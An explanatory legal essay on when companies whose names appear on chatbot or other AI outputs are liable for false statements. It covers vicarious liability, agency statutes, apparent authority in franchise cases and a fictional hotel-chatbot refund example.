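# Brand owners' liability for AI outputs that carry their name

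## What a name on an AI output may tell the reader

Companies now show the public text and pictures that no employee wrote or drew. A retailer's chatbot answers questions about returns, and a search engine writes a summary above its list of links. A company's name nearly always appears on or near these outputs, perhaps in a logo at the top of the chat window, a "Powered by" line underneath, or a watermark (a visible or hidden signal in the output that identifies where it came from). When an output is wrong and somebody loses money by trusting it, that name is often the only information they have about its source.

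A brand owner is the company whose name, logo or other mark appears on or around an AI output. Courts in several countries are working out when a brand owner has to pay for a false output. Sometimes the company is liable because of the mark itself. In other cases it is liable for a different reason, for instance because it controlled the system or because a court treats the output as the company's own statement, and the mark merely helps the customer find the right defendant. The two situations can be hard to tell apart because a mark, such as one word above a chat window, comes with no explanation of what the company means by it.

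### Four meanings of a mark

A reader who sees a company's name on an output could take it in any of four ways:

- "This is our channel": the company runs the website, newspaper or app in which the output appears.
- "Our tool made this": the company's software produced the output.
- "We approve this content": the company has checked the output, or at least stands behind it.
- "We will answer for it": the company will put things right if the output is wrong.

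An outsider could in principle check which channel an AI output came through and which tool produced it. Approval is the company's attitude to the output, and answering for it is a commitment about the future. These differences hardly mattered with a printed brochure. A bank that handed out a leaflet on mortgage rates had usually written it, had somebody senior read it, and expected customers to hold the bank to it. With AI output, some of the four can be true without the others, as was the case with newspapers and hotels long before.

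The *Chicago Sun-Times* provided an example on Sunday 18 May 2025, when it ran a summer supplement, "Heat Index", with a reading list of fifteen titles. The first ten books do not exist, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025). Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI for the list and had not checked the output. He wrote for King Features, a syndicator (a company that sells ready-made features to newspapers), which has a strict policy against using AI to create material, as Bauder (2025) reported in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*. The Sun-Times had licensed the supplement, and its spokesperson told Axios that the newsroom had neither created nor approved it, but the cover carried only the paper's name. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the same supplement, and its publisher said the same about her newsroom.

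The name on the cover accurately identified only the newspaper that distributed the list. Neither newspaper had made the tool, and neither newsroom had approved the list. Bauder could not establish who at King Features was responsible for editing the piece, so it is possible that nobody properly approved it.

The Sun-Times did, however, take some responsibility for the section. In a statement reproduced in *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025), it accepted that readers expect "content with our name on it" to meet its editorial standards, and called it unacceptable not to have told them that outsiders produced the section. It did not charge subscribers for that edition, removed the section from the electronic version, and promised to label licensed material in future. The episode is good evidence of what readers expect from a name, but because the newspaper was responding to public criticism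 and not a court order, it is weak evidence of what the law requires.

A company's tool can also produce something the company does not approve. Google warns in the terms for its generative AI services that they may produce inaccurate or offensive content that "doesn't represent Google's views". This is hard to dispute as a description, because the model answers within seconds and nobody at Google reads the answer first. The hotel company Marriott's *Terms of Use*, revised in April 2026, include a similar disclaimer for the AI search on its website. Guests agree that the answers may contain material inaccuracies, that they should not rely on any answer without confirming it independently, and that the content may not reflect "Marriott's views or values".

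Marriott's position is harder to defend than Google's. Google offers a general tool and cannot know what people will ask it, whereas Marriott offers its search to people looking for a hotel, on a site that exists to sell them one. No employee can approve each answer, but Marriott did approve the tool it uses to inform customers about its own business, and one could fairly call that approval in advance. Whether approving the system amounts to approving its output is a recurring question in the AI cases.

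Approval does not imply a willingness to pay when something turns out badly. A restaurant guide that awards a window sticker approves of the cooking, but diners do not ask the guide to pay for a bad dinner. Businesses take a similar position on their own advertising. Choice Hotels, the American chain behind Comfort and Quality, shows photographs of rooms on its booking pages to encourage bookings, but its *Terms of Use* describe the photographs as illustrative only and give no warranty that any of them matches the room a guest will get.

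A company's statement that it is not liable for an output does not bind a court. Choice Hotels concedes that some jurisdictions do not allow such limits, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after finding that its website chatbot had misinformed him. For the fourth meaning, the reader therefore needs to find out both whether the company has accepted liability and whether the law will hold it liable anyway.

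### The companies behind one output

Up to four kinds of company may be connected to a single output. The deployer offers the AI system to the public, for instance on its website. The vendor builds or configures the chatbot for the deployer. The developer makes the underlying AI model, and most vendors build on a developer's model instead of making their own. A licensor owns a name and lets another business trade under it, and sometimes has no role in the AI system.

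One company can fill several of these roles. Google is both developer and deployer when a person uses Google's chatbot on Google's own site. The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently and makes the name part of the legal test. The European Commission's AI Act help pages define a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into service "under its own name or trademark". A shop that commissions a chatbot and launches it under the shop's name could therefore be a provider under the Act, though most people would just call it the vendor's customer.

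Licensors are common in the hotel trade, where a local business usually owns or runs the hotel as a franchise and pays a chain for the use of its name, booking system and standards. EHL, a Swiss hospitality school, put the franchised share of hotel rooms worldwide at 63% in 2022. Independent franchisees own and operate every Choice Hotels property outside the United States and most of those inside it. A brand name may also have different owners in different places. Choice Hotels owns the Radisson brands in the Americas, and an unaffiliated company headquartered in Belgium owns them everywhere else. A guest who stays at a Radisson in Chicago and then at one in Brussels has therefore dealt with two brand owners, and quite possibly with two local hotel companies as well.

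A licensor's name can thus appear above an AI output when none of the four meanings is true of the licensor. The chain may not run the hotel's website, may not have made the assistant, may not have approved anything the assistant produces, and may not intend to pay for its mistakes. The guest can still learn from the name that the hotel belongs to the chain's network, but this fifth meaning is much less informative.

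Developers have the opposite worry, that people will read too much into their names. OpenAI's *Design Guidelines* forbid businesses that use its logo to "imply endorsement, or confuse users about sponsorship". A business may name the model it uses if it does so accurately, but it may not put a model's name in its app's title, because OpenAI fears that this confuses the public. OpenAI's terms for apps go further and rule out any design choice that could reasonably lead an outsider to believe that OpenAI created, supported or certified the app. The *Brand Guidelines* of SpaceXSI, another AI developer, similarly forbid implying endorsement, approval or sponsorship.

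A developer that permits a "Powered by" line means only that its tool made the output. But the developer's rules for using the line govern the business that displays it, and the person reading it has never seen them. That person may well think a famous AI company would not allow its name on a chatbot it had not reviewed.

### Legal terms

The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines a contract as "an agreement between parties that imposes legally binding obligations". A tort is a civil wrong or breach of a duty to another person, for which the victim may be able to sue. Careless driving that injures a pedestrian is a tort, and a careless false statement that causes someone to lose money is also a tort under certain conditions. The usual remedy in both contract and tort cases is damages, which is money the losing defendant pays to the person who sued.

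An agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a US federal appeals court's model jury instruction, it is enough that the principal has the right to control how the agent does the work. The agent need not be paid, and the agreement between them may be implied. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of American case law that judges often follow, adds that both sides must consent.

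The legal definitions of "agent" refer to persons, but the AI industry also uses the word for software that carries out tasks by itself. The Sun-Times meant such a program when it explained that a freelancer had "used an AI agent".

A company can become liable in three main ways. It may have to pay for someone else's wrong, as an employer does when its driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and the employer need not have been at fault. A company may also have to pay for its own statement. If a railway's website gives the wrong fare, the railway has misinformed the passenger, whichever employee typed the figure. Finally, it may have to pay because of a product, as when a supermarket sells a kettle under its own label and the kettle, made by another firm, burns the buyer.

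Why a name on an AI output matters depends on the legal claim. If the claim is that one business should pay for another's wrong, the name matters because it may have led the customer to believe that the two were one business or that one spoke for the other. If the claim rests on a company's own statement, the name is evidence of who made the statement. In a product claim, the label itself can make a company liable, because the law may treat a company that sells goods as its own as if it had made them. AI assistants fit none of these claims neatly, because a chatbot is not a person who commits wrongs, nobody at the company wrote its sentences, and it is debatable whether a paragraph of advice is a product.

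### The Harbour example

Suppose a traveller opens the website of a hotel in Harbour, a fictional chain. A local company owns the hotel and runs it under a franchise from the chain, which owns the name. The site has a chat assistant that is also named "Harbour". A vendor built the assistant on a developer's model, and the footer of the chat window shows "Powered by" and the developer's name.

The traveller asks what happens if the trip has to be cancelled. The assistant promises a full refund up to the day of arrival and shows a generated picture of a room with the developer's watermark. The promise is false because the rate is prepaid and non-refundable. The traveller books for 600 dollars, has to cancel two days before the trip, and asks for a refund, which the hotel refuses.

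An AI assistant can easily misstate a hotel's payment or cancellation terms. At Choice Hotels, for example, some rates require payment at booking and others do not, and the right to cancel varies with the rate. An assistant that gives one rule for the whole hotel will be wrong for some guests.

| Company | Role | Where its name appears |
|---|---|---|
| Local hotel | Deployer; owns and runs the hotel and its website | On the website, as a Harbour hotel |
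| Harbour chain | Licensor; owns the Harbour name | On the hotel, the website and the assistant |
| Vendor | Built the assistant | Nowhere |
| Developer | Made the underlying model | In the "Powered by" line and the picture's watermark |

Any of these four could be liable. Real chains try to settle in advance who is liable by directing guests' claims to the local hotel. Marriott describes its booking sites as a reservation platform and makes each property solely responsible for honouring the reservation, while Choice Hotels has guests waive any claim against it over what a franchisee does. The Harbour traveller knows only that the hotel, the website and the assistant share a name.

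The names on the page are a poor guide to what each company did. The chain's name is the most prominent, but the chain may never have seen the assistant. The vendor did more than the chain to shape the answer, but its name doesn't appear. The developer's name appears twice, but its watermark is on the picture, and the traveller's loss came from the sentence about refunds, not the picture.

The example leaves two facts open because real customers rarely know them. One is how tightly the chain controls the hotel's website. It may prescribe every detail of the assistant, including the greeting, or leave such things to each owner. The other is why the assistant got the policy wrong. The hotel may have supplied an old version of its terms, the vendor may have connected the assistant to the wrong page, or the model may have produced a typical hotel policy with no basis in this hotel's terms. All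 of these look the same to the traveller, who loses 600 dollars in each case.

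## Employee, agent or tool: respondeat superior and chatbots

Respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", is the rule that makes an employer vicariously liable for its staff, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. If a receptionist at the Harbour hotel had carelessly told the traveller that the booking was refundable, the hotel could not have escaped liability by blaming the receptionist. The Harbour assistant does part of a receptionist's job, but under US and English law as they stand, the hotel would probably not be liable for it under this rule, though it may well have to pay on other grounds.

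### The rule and the reasons for it

The American Law Institute says an employer is liable for torts that employees commit while acting within the scope of their employment. A claimant therefore has to show an employment relationship, a tort by the employee, and a sufficient link between the tort and the job.

Whether a worker is an employee depends largely on control. A business that controls how somebody does the work, as well as the result, is an employer. If it specifies only the result, it has hired an independent contractor. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for tort rules on AI agents, the business is then generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. A hotel that tells a cleaner which rooms to do, in what order and with which products is the cleaner's employer. If the hotel pays a firm to have the windows clean by Friday, the firm is a contractor.

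An employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. An independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer, which lawyers call a "frolic", is outside that scope. A driver making deliveries is within the scope of employment, but one who has borrowed the van for a weekend at the beach probably isn't.

Courts emphasize different factors when deciding vicarious liability. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004) that vicarious liability is an exception to the principle that people are liable only for their own fault, and applies only where the principal controls, or has the right to control, the agent's physical conduct. The UK Supreme Court was more flexible in *Catholic Child Welfare Society v Various Claimants* (2012). It held a Catholic order liable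 for abuse by members who taught at a school. The order had no employment contract with them, but the relationship was close enough to employment and closely connected to the abuse. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held a children's charity liable for sexual abuse by a care worker, although the charity had made checks before hiring him. The court focused on whether the employer's enterprise had materially increased the risk of the wrong.

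One justification for the rule is that employers choose, train and supervise their staff, and will do so more carefully if they have to pay for their staff's mistakes. Another is that an employer can insure against the loss or spread it across its customers, whereas a receptionist may be unable to pay damages. The enterprise-risk argument in *Bazley* is that, in fairness, a business that creates a risk for its own purposes should bear the loss when the harm occurs.

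These reasons apply to chatbots at least as well as to people. The hotel can change the assistant's instructions once and affect every later conversation, though it usually cannot retrain the underlying model. An AI system cannot pay damages, which is central to the legal scholar Anat Lior's case for holding its principal liable in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). The hotel presumably uses the assistant to save on staff or win bookings, knowing that some of its answers will be wrong.

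### A wrong with nobody to commit it

The doctrine's elements fit chatbots less well than the reasons behind it do. The hotel controls the assistant, perhaps more closely than it could control a receptionist, but an agency relationship also requires consent, and software cannot consent. Lior avoids this problem by treating the system's activation as the start of the agency.

Scope of employment causes less trouble. Lior argues that an AI system has no personal interests to pursue on a frolic, so everything it does falls within the principal's responsibility. Deborah DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, also rejects the frolic comparison, but because she regards a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, so scope of employment does not apply to it.

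DeMott was the chief drafter of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, and comment e to its section 1.04 adopts the same view. Only a person can be a principal or an agent, and "person" includes companies and governments but not computer programs. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other malfunctioning instrument. The comment describes the position "at present", and the American Law Institute published it in 2006, long before chatbots could handle customer service conversations. But it bases the rule on programs having no legal rights or duties, which better software does not change.

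The remaining element, a tort by the employee, is the main obstacle. Vicarious liability transfers a liability that already exists. *Convit v. Wilson* (2009), a District of Columbia decision that Lior quotes, held that the master's liability under respondeat superior cannot exceed the servant's. If a hotel receptionist gives a careless answer, that may be a tort, and the hotel takes on the liability. An AI assistant that gives the same answer owes nobody a duty of care, so there is no liability for the hotel to take on. The hotel can then be liable only directly, for its own conduct or statement.

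The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in 2026 that a party cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool. The Taskforce is an expert body whose legal statements do not bind courts but may well influence them. Its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody intended. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, the Taskforce reasoned that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI tool is not a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

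The distinction can decide a case. Suppose a hotel's receptionist, without bothering to check, falsely promises one traveller a refund, and its chatbot makes the same promise to another. If the other conditions for a negligence claim are met, the hotel is liable to the first traveller even if it trained its receptionists perfectly. The second has to show that the hotel itself was careless. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce would look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than in the output. A hotel that tested its chatbot properly might therefore have a defence that it would not have for a receptionist's mistake.

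### Extending the rule or judging the deployer

Lior wants to close this gap by applying respondeat superior to AI by analogy. The human or company behind the system would be strictly liable, without proof of carelessness. She identifies the principal case by case, looking for whoever was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the system. A shopping mall that owns a security robot and chooses its patrol route is probably the principal if the robot runs over a child. The designer is a principal too if it knew of the malfunction and had not updated the software. Lior would make all the principals jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the whole sum from any of them.

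Lior concedes that the analogy is imperfect, as the principal of an AI system is technically liable in its own right and not vicariously. The difference can matter for insurance, because a policy may cover a company's vicarious liability but not its primary liability. She also puts more weight on strict liability than on how closely software resembles employees. That makes her proposal easier to defend but the analogy less important, since a legislature could impose strict liability on deployers without calling chatbots employees. Lior was still arguing for agency law in 2025, in the podcast interview *The Legal Maze of AI Liability* (Frazier and Lior, 2025).

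*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, reports two further concerns about the comparison, both from Noam Kolt: that it is hard to determine what an AI agent knows, and that the limits of its authority may be unclear. Both matter when a court has to decide what an agent should have told its principal or whether it exceeded its instructions.

Ian Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also start from agency but put more weight on people's conduct. Because AI programs lack intentions, they argue, the law should hold those who design and deploy them to objective standards, often reasonable care. People would answer for what a program does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, and for hosting one they should have known might cause harm. They add that a business should not generally get a lower duty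 of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

It is not obvious how to keep that last promise under a negligence standard. Ayres and Balkin treat an AI system that invents crimes and attributes them to real people like a defectively designed product, and they reject the comparison with a careless journalist. Suppose the Harbour assistant gives one wrong answer in ten thousand, and no reasonable design could do better. Under the product comparison, the hotel has met its duty. But it would have had to pay if a receptionist had carelessly given one wrong answer in ten thousand, so it gains by replacing the receptionist with the assistant.

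Ayres and Balkin could reply that a refund promise is closer to a contract than to defamation, and they would hold a principal to contracts that its AI agent makes. This answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't cover statements that never become part of a contract, such as a wrong answer about whether the hotel has a lift. Strict liability seems easiest to justify for such questions, where the hotel already has the correct answer and the guest has to ask for it.

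The choice of rule also affects how much compensation the victim gets. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, points out that somebody has to bear any fault jurors assign to an AI system. Treating the system as an employee would add its share to the deployer's. Suppose jurors put 20% of the fault on the Harbour traveller for not reading the booking terms, 20% on the hotel for poor testing and 60% on the assistant. If the hotel is also responsible for the assistant's share, it pays 480 of the 600 dollars. If each party pays only for its own fault, the traveller gets 120. The study also notes that a common standard for human and AI workers might discourage companies from replacing staff simply to avoid liability.

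One objection to strict liability is that it does not prevent harm that nobody could practicably have prevented. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises this objection for people who deploy AI agents they cannot perfectly monitor. It proposes that people run their agents through special corporations called "A-corps". A corporation is a legal person, so there would again be somebody capable of committing the wrong, though its owners' liability would normally be limited. Lior's answer to the objection is that strict liability affects how much a business uses a risky system, as well as how carefully. A hotel that pays for every wrong answer may send refund questions to a human.

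Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that none of this requires making the software a legal person. They separate an AI system's legal status from the question of who should answer for its conduct, and argue that attributing the conduct to people and companies achieves the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood.

### Employees and vendors behind the assistant

Respondeat superior still applies to the people who set up and maintain an assistant. If a hotel employee carelessly uploaded last year's cancellation terms, the employee may have committed a tort, and the hotel would be liable for it as the employer. A vendor complicates matters because it is a separate business with its own employees. A hotel that asks a vendor for a working assistant and lets the vendor decide how to build it has probably hired an independent contractor.

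The reason for the false refund promise can therefore determine whether the rule helps.

| Why the assistant was wrong | Who may have been careless | Does respondeat superior make the hotel liable? |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel supplied an old version of its terms | A hotel employee | Yes, if the employee committed a tort |
| The vendor connected the assistant to the wrong page | The vendor's staff | Generally no, because the vendor is a contractor |
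| The model produced a typical hotel policy | Possibly nobody | No, unless an employee was careless in choosing or testing the system |

The vendor would be vicariously liable for its own staff, but the traveller might not have a claim against those staff. Courts are cautious about compensating purely financial losses between strangers, and the vendor's staff never dealt with the traveller.

The contractor rule does not excuse the hotel's own carelessness, such as hiring an obviously incompetent vendor or ignoring complaints about wrong answers. Some duties are also "non-delegable", meaning that a business cannot discharge them simply by outsourcing the work. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a British NHS trust, a public hospital body, that buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust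 cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. These duties are rare and typically arise in places such as schools, prisons and care homes, so a hotel is unlikely to owe one for its answers about refunds.

Treating an AI system as an independent contractor would free the deployer from liability and leave the victim with nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person. Some people might make the comparison because a deployer often sets a goal and leaves the system to find the means. If an AI agent chooses harmful means by itself, *Acting with AI* would place liability on the developer or deployer that gave it such wide freedom, instead of automatically on the user who set the goal. The Harbour hotel is the deployer, so it could not use the comparison to escape liability.

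The chain's liability depends on its control over the hotel, which is a legal person and can commit a tort. *Kerl* is a useful precedent because it concerned a franchise. An employee on work release from jail left an Arby's restaurant during a shift and shot two people, and the victims' side argued that Arby's was liable for the franchisee's poor supervision. The Wisconsin court disagreed, holding that brand standards were not enough and that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the daily operation of the part of the business that caused the harm.

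The Harbour chain's rules about logos and colours would therefore not make it liable for the hotel's carelessness with the assistant. If the chain dictated how the assistant handled refund questions, the case against it would be much stronger. The traveller might not need vicarious liability, because the chain itself could have been careless. The shared name could still make the chain liable under apparent authority, which depends on what the chain led guests to believe.

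Funding a service without a right to control it does not create vicarious liability either. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), which DeMott discusses, a website posted an email accusing a woman of possessing looted paintings, and the defendants she sued included the site's commercial sponsor, which had provided 8,000 dollars. All the judges agreed that the sponsor was not vicariously liable, because its agreement gave it no right to control what the site published. A developer whose name appears in a "Powered by" line could make a similar argument about what the hotel does with the developer's model, although it would still be responsible for any fault in the model itself.

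### Statutes on automated acts

Contract law addressed the lack of a human decision-maker much earlier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. Under section 14, two electronic agents, or an electronic agent and a person, can form a contract even if nobody on the automated side knew about it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official commentary this includes acts carried out through an electronic agent. The federal E-SIGN Act bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound.

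The word "agent" is misleading here. DeMott notes that neither statute counts an electronic agent as a person, and that UETA's commentary calls it a machine and a tool. The statutes give the tool's actions legal effect but do not make it anyone's employee. The Harbour hotel could not avoid a refund promise merely because no employee had seen it, but it could still argue under ordinary contract law that the real terms were those on the booking page, which listed a non-refundable rate.

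UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can adopt as legislation. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever used the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not defeat attribution. The accompanying guide gives a non-exhaustive list of factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited from the action. The name displayed on the screen is not among the listed factors.

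UNCITRAL keeps attribution separate from liability. Attributing the refund promise to the hotel is usually a preliminary step, and other law determines whether the hotel must honour it. The Model Law also leaves the hotel free to pursue the vendor.

Article 8, which is optional, would let the hotel disown the promise only if the hotel could not reasonably have expected the assistant's action and the traveller knew, or had reason to know, that the hotel did not expect it. The hotel would struggle to show either. Chatbots are known to make such mistakes, and many hotels offer refunds up to the day of arrival, so the promise would not have looked strange to a traveller.

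Other sources also treat software as the deployer's instrument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that an Indian court would take the same approach and treat the deployer as bound, and a German court has called a chatbot a technical means of the company that uses it.

Two US states have also directly addressed the defense that the AI did it. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a business that breaks a consumer protection law enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement or committed the offending act. The provision does not create a general rule for negligence claims.

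California's rule is broader. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The state Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from the California Federation of Labor Unions and opposition from the technology group TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce.

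The law firm Baker Botts describes AB 316's prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The law does not make anyone strictly liable, so a claimant must still prove an ordinary claim such as negligence. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or entities, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The Harbour hotel could not plead that the model invented the refund policy by itself, but it could argue that the vendor had connected the assistant to the wrong page or that nobody could have foreseen the error.

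Foreseeability may become the main point of dispute, since a company that cannot blame the system's autonomy may argue that its behaviour was unpredictable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injury caused by AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the precise way the harm came about was novel or obscure. That argument is easier to make about a refund answer than about a physical accident, because wrong answers are the most familiar failure of chatbots. A hotel whose terms warn guests that its AI answers may be inaccurate, as Marriott's do, would find it especially hard to claim that it did not expect an inaccurate answer.

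AB 316 covers the Harbour hotel because it used the assistant, and the vendor and developer because they built or modified the technology. The chain probably also counts as a user if it commissioned the assistant for all its hotels, but merely allowing a franchisee to put the Harbour name on a chatbot may not count as developing, modifying or using AI.

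## Apparent authority: when a shared name makes one company answer for another

A chain that merely licenses its name to a hotel has too little control over it to be liable under respondeat superior. But it may be liable under apparent authority, the doctrine that protects people who reasonably trust an appearance a company has created. Hotel guests see the name over the door and never see the franchise agreement. Because apparent authority depends on what outsiders could see, a brand name can matter more here than elsewhere in agency law.

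### Where apparent authority comes from

Section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement defines apparent authority as the power of an agent "or other actor" to affect a principal's legal relations with outsiders. The power exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the actor has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's "manifestations". A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys to other people that such authority exists. Under section 3.03, only the principal's own manifestation can create the power.

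Suppose the Harbour hotel puts a man in uniform behind its reception desk and privately tells him never to agree to a late check-out, but he agrees to one anyway. The hotel has to honour it, because it placed him where guests expect to find someone who can make that decision, and the guest could not have known about the instruction.

The leading English case is *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A director named Kapoor ran a property company's business as if he were its managing director, although the board had never appointed him to that role. He hired a firm of architects, and the company refused to pay, arguing that he had no authority to hire them. The Court of Appeal made the company pay. Singha Roy explains that the board knew what Kapoor was doing and let him continue, and so represented to outsiders that he could make contracts of that kind.

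Lord Justice Diplock set conditions for a claim of apparent authority. People with actual authority to manage the company's business must represent that the agent may make this kind of contract, and the outsider must rely on that representation when entering the contract. LawTeacher's *Actual Authority and Apparent Authority* quotes his description of actual and apparent authority as "quite independent of one another", so an agent can have one without the other.

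Agents cannot create their own authority by claiming it. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If a stranger in the lobby poses as Harbour's regional manager and sells a guest a cheap suite, the hotel owes the guest nothing. It might owe something if it had lent the stranger a desk or watched him do this for a week without stopping him.

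A company that has made no manifestation of authority can still be liable under section 2.05 of the Restatement, which covers estoppel. The section applies when an outsider relied on the belief to their detriment and the company either carelessly caused that belief or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

In injury cases, courts often speak of apparent agency rather than apparent authority. Many use the two terms interchangeably. Courts that distinguish them say that apparent authority extends the powers of a real agent, while apparent agency treats two businesses as principal and agent although they are not. In injury cases, courts usually start from section 267 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency. Under that section, if a business represents someone as its agent, and a customer justifiably relies on that person's care or skill as a result, the business is liable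 for the harm as if the representation were true.

### When a logo counts as a representation

Augustine Gizzi was a regular customer at a Texaco service station in Westville, New Jersey. In 1965 its operator, Russell Hinman, offered him a 1958 Volkswagen van for 400 dollars and promised to put it in good working order. Hinman fitted a new master brake cylinder, but the brakes failed on Gizzi's first drive and the van hit the back of a tractor trailer, seriously injuring Gizzi and his passenger. The two men sued Texaco, although Hinman had sold the van on his own behalf and Texaco had received none of the money.

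In *Gizzi v. Texaco, Inc.* (1971), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that a jury should decide whether Hinman, who ran a Texaco station, had apparent authority to sell a used car on Texaco's behalf. It accepted that a principal can signal an agent's authority to the whole community through signs and advertising. The station displayed Texaco's insignia and its slogan, "Trust your car to the man who wears the star". Texaco's national advertising was meant to convey that its dealers were skilled at servicing cars, and Gizzi testified that this had given him confidence in the company. About 30% of Texaco dealers sold used cars, and staff in a Texaco office across the road knew that this station did. *Time*'s "Stars in His Eyes" reported that the case had alarmed other companies with confident slogans, including Avis and Westinghouse.

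Judge Seitz, dissenting in the Third Circuit, was willing to assume that customers could believe Hinman was Texaco's agent when he sold petrol, oil and tyres, but thought it unreasonable to believe this when he sold a used van.

In *Miller v. McDonald's Corp.* (1997), a customer sued after biting into a heart-shaped sapphire in a Big Mac. A franchisee, 3K Restaurants, owned and ran the restaurant under an agreement that called it an independent contractor responsible for any injury claims. The trial judge dismissed the case against McDonald's, but the Oregon Court of Appeals revived it on two grounds. The first was actual control, because McDonald's manuals prescribed precisely how 3K had to handle and prepare food. The second was apparent agency, which would not require any actual control.

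On apparent agency, the court relied on the uniformity that McDonald's imposed. To attract the public to the whole system, McDonald's required staff to wear its uniforms, packaging to carry only its trademarks, and the menu and building to match its national advertising. The court found the same pattern in earlier cases, including *Billops* (1978), in which Hilton had forbidden a franchisee to name anyone but Hilton as the hotel's management. A franchisor that works to make its own restaurants and its franchisees' restaurants look identical has little basis for complaint when customers can't tell them apart.

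Two years earlier, the Florida Supreme Court had taken nearly the opposite view in *Mobil Oil Corp. v. Bransford* (1995). An attendant at a Mobil Mini Mart punched a customer, Jeremy Bransford, and broke bones in his face. Mobil owned the premises but leased them to Alan Berman, who ran the business. Bransford pointed to the station's Mobil signs and products and to the support that Mobil's representatives gave Berman. The court held that these fell short of even the minimum representation needed for apparent authority, because people understand that a franchise logo does not necessarily mean that the franchisor controls the business. Something more must have conveyed to the customer that Mobil had substantial control.

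Justice Shaw dissented, citing Mobil's contracts. In the lease, Mobil recorded that it had fostered motorists' confidence in stations bearing its trademarks, and it required Berman to train and supervise his staff to keep service standards high. In *Buyers, Beware*, Brett Brosseit (1996) called the ruling an "abrogation" of the apparent authority doctrine. Federal judges in Florida still apply it, and the citations collected on Syfert's *Mobil Oil Corp. v. Bransford* page include a 2024 case against Choice Hotels.

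The Florida and Oregon courts disagree mainly about what ordinary customers know. Alabama's Supreme Court had also thought it common knowledge that independent dealers use oil companies' logos (*Wood v. Shell Oil*, 1986). The Oregon court answered that this was an argument for a jury, and that McDonald's was expecting the public to know more about franchising than it does. Neither the Florida nor the Oregon court cited any evidence of what customers believe. Oregon's approach seems better, because this is a question of fact and a jury can at least hear evidence on it. But a franchisor may then not learn until trial whether its sign was a representation. *Gizzi* and *Miller* are also weaker precedents than they first appear, because both courts held only that a jury could find for the customer.

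### Notice that somebody else runs the business

A franchisor can weaken the appearance of agency by disclosing who owns the business. In the Oregon case, 3K's representatives testified that a sign near the restaurant's counter named the owners, but the customer had not noticed it. The court left the jury to decide whether the sign was visible enough and whether a single sign could undo the impression that everything else in the restaurant created.

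The position of a notice of separate ownership matters. In 1988, the same federal appeals court ruled for the guests in one Holiday Inn case, where the only notice was in the restaurant, which they had no reason to enter before checking in. It ruled against the guest in another, where the notice was at the registration desk. A franchisee's own trading name can also count against apparent agency. In *Dalia v. Electronic Realty Associates*, a Florida appeals court found no apparent agency where an estate agency traded as Northgate Realty and its franchise terms required it to present itself as independently owned and operated.

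A hotel may also host a separate business, much as a hotel website hosts a vendor's chatbot. Recreation Law's *Apparent Agency requires actual acts to hold a hotel liable* describes a 2004 case about guests at a Holiday Inn in Montego Bay who blamed a tour company for their injuries. The company had a desk in the hotel, but its ticket described it as an independent contractor. The court ruled for the hotel's owner.

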